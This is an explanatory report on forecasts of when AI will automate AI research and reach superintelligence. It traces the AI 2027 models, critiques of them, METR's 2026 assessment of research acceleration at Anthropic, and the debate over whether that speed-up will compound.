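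In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long the later steps would take. For each step, they first guessed how many years human researchers would need without AI's help or more training compute. Then they guessed how many times faster research would go with the AI that existed by then.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median in the simulations | Speed-up of research | Human research to the next milestone |
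|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Fixed at March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The first speed-up is fairly modest. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought superhuman coders would write code about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. The bigger speed-ups come when AI makes those decisions too.

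As the speed-up rises smoothly from one milestone to the next, AI completes the four years of human research in about five months, the 19 years in under four months and the 95 years in about two months. The total is 118 years of human research in roughly ten months. The simulations, which vary the inputs, give a median of 13 months.

The last step is the weakest part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the human research it requires is 2.4 years to a million years, so the figure of 95 years means very little. Their interval for superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100, even if the superhuman coder arrives on time.

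### When the superhuman coder would arrive

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two models to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extended METR's trend. It started from the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes, and assumed the horizon would double every 4.5 months, a pace between the long-run rate and the recent one. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's kind of task, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

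They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They argued that someone who can manage a month-long project needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years requires about 16 doublings, which take 6.1 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but 3.1 years if each is 10% shorter than the last.

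The second model, which Lifland trusted more, started with AI matching the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. It then added time for the parts of a real job that the test leaves out, such as working in a huge codebase or without ready-made checks. Lifland's middle estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and Jurkovic's to 33. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who contributed to the forecast, allowed 75 months. They expected much more trouble with large codebases and with work that can't be checked automatically.

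Their overall forecasts for the superhuman coder, which also allowed for factors the models left out, differed accordingly. The median was 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, all later than the story's date. Schwarz explained FutureSearch's forecast in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*.

### Criticism of the curves

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of these models, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In it, titotal pointed out that if every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. All the doublings together take the first doubling time divided by 0.1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

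Neither the starting horizon nor the target affects that limit. When a Reddit user started the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast meant to depend on what AI can do today should change far more than that.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other only a few months. METR's dozen or so data points could not show which was right, so the choice of curve largely determined the forecast.

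The AI Futures Project replied that an AI better than people at tasks of any length would have an unlimited horizon, so the trend must eventually rise steeply. This argument requires a different definition of the horizon from METR's, which is based on how often a model succeeds. Even a model that outperforms everyone might fail at most thousand-year tasks. The group later proposed defining the horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. That definition allows an infinite horizon, but the argument doesn't establish when the horizon would become infinite. In the 2025 model, that date came from the 10% figure, which Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen by judgement.

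Another of titotal's criticisms concerned how much AI was already speeding up research. Applied to past years, the model's formula implied that AI progress in early 2025 was at least two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made progress on algorithms only 3% to 30% faster.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged a bug in that formula. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the speed-up halfway there should be 1.87, but the program used 3.06. The mistake had made the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months too early. Correcting the formula also removes most of the mismatch titotal had found, because the speed-up now approaches 1 in earlier years instead of falling below it.

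A graph the group had shared widely did not come from the model. Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative, and he and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the errors. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and argued that a rough model was better than none. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This objection is fair for the details but not for the curve, because past data were the main evidence for the curve.

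Lifland had already revised both models in May, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns.

### How the December 2025 model works

In December the group replaced both models with one, the AI Futures Model. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computing power and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The model then repeats these steps:

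1. *Coding.* As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the company's coding. METR's time horizon sets the level at which it can do all of it.
2. *Experiments.* Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, but each experiment also needs computing power, which becomes the bottleneck.
3. *Research taste.* Better choices of direction and experiment make each experiment more valuable. AI starts to help here once its judgement is better than that of some of the staff.
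4. *Better algorithms.* The experiments make algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

Diminishing returns slow the last step, because researchers find the easier improvements first. In the original *AI 2027* models, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast. In the new model, a single doubling of research effort helps a great deal at first, but its effect on the growth rate fades. Faster growth can last only if research effort keeps rising faster than before.

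Whether AI can keep raising it by itself depends mainly on research taste. In simplified form, the model says that

growth rate of efficiency = research effort / (efficiency)^β

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed and only taste improves. Research effort then rises in proportion to (efficiency)^m, where m measures how quickly taste improves. If m is larger than β, growth keeps accelerating. If it is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

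Lifland's middle values were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, and ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took roughly 70% as long as the last, and ten took about three times as long as the first. The difference comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group based this estimate on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other skills. Nobody had measured research taste directly. In 38% of the simulations, taste alone still produced accelerating growth.

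Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* studies the same loop but relies mainly on past gains in algorithmic efficiency. These gains are easier to measure, but they are less direct evidence of the skill that matters once AI has taken over the coding.

### Why the date moved three to five years

With every input at Lifland's middle value, the earlier time-horizon model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the horizon accelerated, or September 2028 if it grew at a steady rate. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference from the January 2027 date as follows:

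| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mainly about the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |
| A smaller boost from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

The two years in the second row come from diminishing returns and from lower estimates of how much partly automated coding helps. The bug accounts for some of the drop in those estimates.

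Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model rather than from disappointing AI progress in 2025. Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to mid-2032 for the somewhat easier Automated Coder. In April he had already forecast a later date than the models did because he suspected they contained mistakes.

The new date still depended on the shape of METR's trend. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave an Automated Coder in 2029. When he assumed steady exponential growth instead of acceleration, the date moved to 2034, and when he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, it moved back to 2030. He was unsure whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or a hundred years. He suspected that growth had been fast since 2024 because companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a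 model by rewarding successful attempts, and that they could not keep expanding it at that rate.

Kokotajlo would have preferred to extrapolate labour uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. This is closer to the input the model requires, but there was no reliable series of measurements. Researchers at Anthropic reported in a survey that AI had more than doubled their productivity, while a METR study found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them.

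### Kokotajlo's medians during 2025

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022. The AI Futures Project later collected his statements, which did not always refer to the same milestone.

| Date of statement | Median | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | The intelligence explosion |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
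| November 2025 | Around 2030 | His "timelines", with no milestone named |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI, in the sense of TED-AI |

In February he changed his mind mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. In December he went further because he trusted the new model more than his own intuition, which was still that the Automated Coder was less than five years away. He expected much the same events as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later. He gave a 9% chance that they would happen by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

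Lifland's median for AGI also moved later, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The two men used the same model and data, but by January 2026 their medians were four years apart.

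## How forecasts moved during 2026

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032. Both forecasters moved their medians to earlier dates in April and again in August. In November, the AI Futures Project concluded from evidence inside Anthropic that AI would probably be able to take over AI research altogether in 2027.

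### April: faster coding agents

The April change came mainly from METR's time horizons. Early in the year METR revised its test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and the new version showed faster progress. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year (doubling roughly every three and a half months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling roughly every seven and a half months). The article forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Kokotajlo had suspected the same in December.

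The next models stayed on the fast trend. After METR tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

At a steady pace, ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one, so the first change saves 15 months. The second change removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six months. In Kokotajlo's model, later doublings take less time, so both changes save less. His median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, and their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

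The first change rests on measurements, but the second is a judgement about one model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* also cites as evidence that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. In addition, some company researchers whom the group respected expected automated AI research sooner than the group did and were sticking to their predictions.

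In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own story and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% comes from grouping the predictions by type before averaging, and counting every prediction equally gives 75%. By July, new data had raised the 65% figure to about 75% as well.

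### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covers a much wider range of opinion, with more than 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute started the panel in the summer of 2025 and plans to question participants regularly for three years, mostly about outcomes that can eventually be checked.

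In the early rounds, experts expected AI to have large effects on work, science and electricity use by 2040, but they did not expect superintelligence soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half of the uncertainty.

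The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. Researchers used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The experts probably expected slower progress in mathematics than there has been, although an early success is consistent with their forecast.

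In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the eighth round of its panel survey, which covered dates for AGI, AI's overall effect on society and METR's time horizons in the near future. It repeated a question from the first round, which no earlier round had done. Asking the same panel twice detects changes of mind better than surveying a new sample each time, as AI Impacts does. But the panel answered at least five months before METR's report on Anthropic, which changed more forecasts than anything else that year.

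### August: labour uplift and revenue

By August the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to forecast when one would arrive. One is based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is labour uplift measured for programming alone.

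The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so only the part above 1 measures what AI contributes. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Some of the increase came from one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about three and a half months.

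Kokotajlo's calculation used more cautious numbers:

1. AI currently makes coding twice as fast, so uplift minus one is 1.
2. An Automated Coder would make it 20 times as fast, so uplift minus one would be 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings.
4. At five months each, that is 21 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The current uplift is uncertain. The average answer in Anthropic's April survey was 4. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7 by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covered all AI research work, not only coding. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

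| Input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's middle values | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4, from the staff survey | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's range | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, the bottom of METR's range | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | March 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32, from the full model | September 2028 |

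The forecast dates for uplifts of 1.04 and 4 are only about two and a half years apart, even though AI would be almost useless to programmers at the lower uplift and indispensable at the higher one. This is an advantage over the time-horizon method, where guesses about the required horizon ranged from a month to a century.

The doubling time matters as much, and it is based largely on staff's reports about themselves. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues reply that a constant tendency to exaggerate would not create a trend, and that the exaggeration would have had to grow a lot to produce three doublings in under a year. That is a reasonable defence, although staff whose company is promoting AI coding might well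 grow more enthusiastic over time.

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder.

For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates, and he became more confident as a result. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group admitted that its members might have leaned unconsciously towards numbers that confirmed their views. These were the three forecasters' overall dates for the Automated Coder:

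| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple calculation suggests, mainly because in the full model the doublings get shorter as AI automates more of the work. The August dates are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. It was unclear whether the April dates were too, so some of the change since April may come from adding this condition.

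### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outside forecasters had relied on what AI companies chose to publish. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it called a higher figure plausible. METR later used one of the private indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

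METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on access that Anthropic gave METR's staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work.

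Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or another AI can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

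That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Under these assumptions, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be a barely noticeable acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', or because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. If the index did understate it, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real, because METR compared the past year with a starting rate that was too low.

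The unreleased models are the best reason to think that progress has sped up lastingly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos came out and normal progress otherwise. The internal models released to staff since then fit a faster trend better than a single jump, and they raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

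### How much of it is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" 80%.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, but staff described "signs of life". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of data or computing power holding back progress. *AI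 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

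The redactions affect the 80% figure most. Outsiders can argue about the benchmark trend, but Anthropic removed the reasons for attributing it to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, which offers some reassurance. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report Anthropic had issued in August. The review agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. The AI Futures Project did not know this when it published its August forecast.

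### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

To double the rate of progress, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. Cotra built the biological-anchors model and now works at METR, but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

The first step separates algorithms from computing power. If each normally provides half of the growth in effective compute and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double total growth, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms normally provide two thirds of the growth, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's figure might be too high and AI might not have caused all of the speedup.

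The next step is to separate researchers' labour from the computing power they need for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply labour by four to nine to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. That multiple must keep growing, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that after several months it would need to be about 10.

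This is more like giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes outside the company than like having ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way.

In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is surprisingly close to the estimate of 10, but the agreement is only weak support for either number. Staff voted by clicking on emojis, METR called the result very loose evidence, and Cotra says the true figure could be well above or below 10.

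Even so, the estimate shows why METR's report shocked forecasters so much. In August Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2. Replacing that with 10 in his simple formula leaves only 1.1 more doublings before the Automated Coder, or between five and six months. The comparison is rough because Cotra's figure covers all research work and is based on overall progress, while Kokotajlo's was for coding alone.

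### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's report. They estimated from METR's findings that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which gives 1.7 when added to 1. The same calculation gives only 1.3 if it starts from METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers.

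In *AI 2027*, AI-driven acceleration doesn't reach 1.7 until five months later. Three months before this comparison, the group had judged that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. That earlier estimate averaged many measures, while the new comparison uses only the one that matters most for the feedback loop.

The AI Futures Model had not predicted this acceleration. In August, even its fastest version, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. The group therefore tried several simpler ways to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive, then returned to the model.

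| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Use a small model by Tom Davidson, in which software alone sustains an intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
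| Keep only the runs of the full model that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The fourth method gives two dates because its result depends on when the speed-up began. It gives December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, and July if AI contributed almost nothing until a year ago, since growth would then have been steeper. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives September or July, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs.

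Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates are too late if the feedback loop is real. The last row includes that speed-up, but an acceleration of 1.7 was so unlikely in the model that the row relies on a small and unusual set of runs. In those runs, AI already has about as much research taste as a typical researcher. When the forecasters also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the runs that met both conditions than in most of the runs that reached 1.7.

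The methods are not really independent, because nearly all use data from one company and several use its employees' estimates of their own productivity. If METR's 80% is too high or the 1.9 reflects a slow starting period, most of the forecast dates would move later together. Lifland and colleagues wrote the forecast quickly because they considered the news urgent, and warned that it might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions. They had investigated why the model had been wrong but had not reached a firm answer.

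All of the group's forecasters now expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown in AI development. Kokotajlo, who had given the earliest dates, had previously put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually everything, would arrive before 2028. A forecaster at 65% has a median within 2027, whereas Kokotajlo's median in April was July 2029. Critics, including Tadepalli (2026) in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, mostly dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI.

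### Other forecasters

Davidson, whose 2023 model combined computing power with the automation of research, now also expects AI research to be fully automated considerably sooner. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. His estimate of the chance that an intelligence explosion would follow rose less, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

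Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said it would be surprising, but not shocking, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thought people were right to move their dates earlier, though he worried that some were going too far. He also thought many should have moved them months before. Six weeks before METR's report, for instance, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. That criticism seems fair, but Anthropic was describing its own product, and an outside team that could examine the data gave people a better reason to believe the estimate.

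The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading figures in AI, announced a shorter forecast on 13 November. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz describes this as superintelligence by 2030, but matching the best experts in every field is closer to TED-AI.

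A major reason for Patel's change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That evidence is public and doesn't depend on Anthropic's data, so it gives some separate support for earlier dates. But like METR's benchmarks, it covers tasks that are unusually well specified. A computer can often check a mathematical proof, while much of what top experts do in other fields is harder to grade.

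## Whether superintelligence follows quickly: the dispute at the end of 2026

Both sides accept that AI is speeding up AI research. They disagree about how large the speed-up is, whether it will reinforce itself, and whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Superintelligence could arrive in 2027 or 2028 only if the speed-up is large and the answer to the other two questions is yes.

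### How the speed-up could compound

The case for fast arrival starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra calculated that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour, and about ten times once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

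The result depends on how strongly labour affects progress on algorithms. If progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the range falls from 4 to 9 down to 3.5 to 7.4. With a power of 0.4, it rises to 6 to 16.

Before AI helped much with research, companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips, which made up for ideas becoming harder to find. If AI doubles the pace of progress, the easy ideas run out faster while hiring continues at roughly the old rate, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. But faster progress also produces better AI sooner, and better AI helps researchers more. If AI improves quickly enough to offset the shortage of easy ideas, progress keeps accelerating.

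A simplified calculation shows how much the timing depends on the amount of progress needed for each doubling of the pace. Suppose that over the year to October 2026, AI raised the pace of progress from normal to twice normal. If the next doubling needs the same amount of progress, it takes half the time, because progress is now twice as fast. The other columns assume that each doubling needs two or three times as much progress as the one before.

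| Pace of AI progress | Same amount each time | Twice as much each time | Three times as much each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | October 2026 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| 4 times | April 2027 | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| 8 times | July 2027 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| 16 times | August 2027 | October 2029 | Late 2033 |

If each doubling takes the same amount of progress, all the later doublings fit into the year before October 2027. This agrees with Cotra's remark that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the pace also becomes infinite on a fixed date, the same fault that titotal found in the curves behind *AI 2027*. The pattern must break down at some point, and nobody knows whether that will happen before or after AI overtakes people.

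If METR repeated its study in October 2027, the result would clearly show which column is closest. A repeat in April 2027 might not, because the pace would then be 4 times normal in the fastest case and a little under 3 times normal in the next, and METR's range for 2026 already runs from 1.3 to 3 times.

In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" a related threshold, its own definition of dramatic acceleration. The definition requires progress at twice the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

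Progress in mathematics gives another reason to expect compounding. Patel (2026) points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, and that it does best on well-defined problems where persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields help. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies hardly need this, because they want training methods that work and don't much mind whether anybody understands why. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas even thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier from existing ideas.

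That is a good argument about the kind of work involved, but Patel's figures for how much AI already contributes are weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000. Both figures measure how much researchers use AI, and people can use a tool much more without getting much more done.

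### What a sevenfold uplift would mean

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but published a list of objections on 22 November. One objection is that the uplift in Cotra's calculation is too large to believe. Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at about 12 in informal polls, and Tadepalli had earlier used an uplift of 7 to explain the acceleration.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an uplift of 4 to mean that a company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, meetings included, in every hour. Tadepalli calculated that with an uplift of 7, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier models.

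The arithmetic uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Making labour seven times as fast multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Cutting computing power to 9% of its former level divides progress by the same amount. The 98% figure follows if a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, since a team cut to 2% of its size would then work at a seventh of its old speed.

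A company that would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI must be close to having an Automated Coder, so anyone who believes in a sevenfold uplift should expect that milestone very soon. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject the trade if asked.

OpenAI did ask its researchers about such trades. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly higher.

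The estimates of 1.3 and 12 differ partly because people were making different comparisons. OpenAI asked about the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2, still far from 7. The wording of the polls may also matter. Tadepalli doubts that people who report being 12 times as productive would also say they were 1,100% more productive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, a fivefold gain, but admits this was an unusual burst of work.

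A randomised trial does not rely on self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants, randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

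Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 belong to roughly the same generation, so the pilot suggests that 1.3 is too low, at least for this kind of task. But making a program run faster suits AI almost ideally, because each change can be tested immediately. A larger trial would need to cover several kinds of research, including choosing what to investigate, and give some participants no AI at all. Such a trial would do much to settle the dispute, but METR has already found that people who expect AI to help them are reluctant to work without it.

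### The part played by chips

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the computing power used for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no extra help.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adds that Anthropic had good reason to provide the extra compute. When researchers can test ideas several times as fast, it makes sense to give them several times as many chips. If labour and chips grow at the same rate, the model's exponents imply that labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and chips for 45%. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Under this split, AI's work would account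 for 44% of the total acceleration and the extra chips for 36%.

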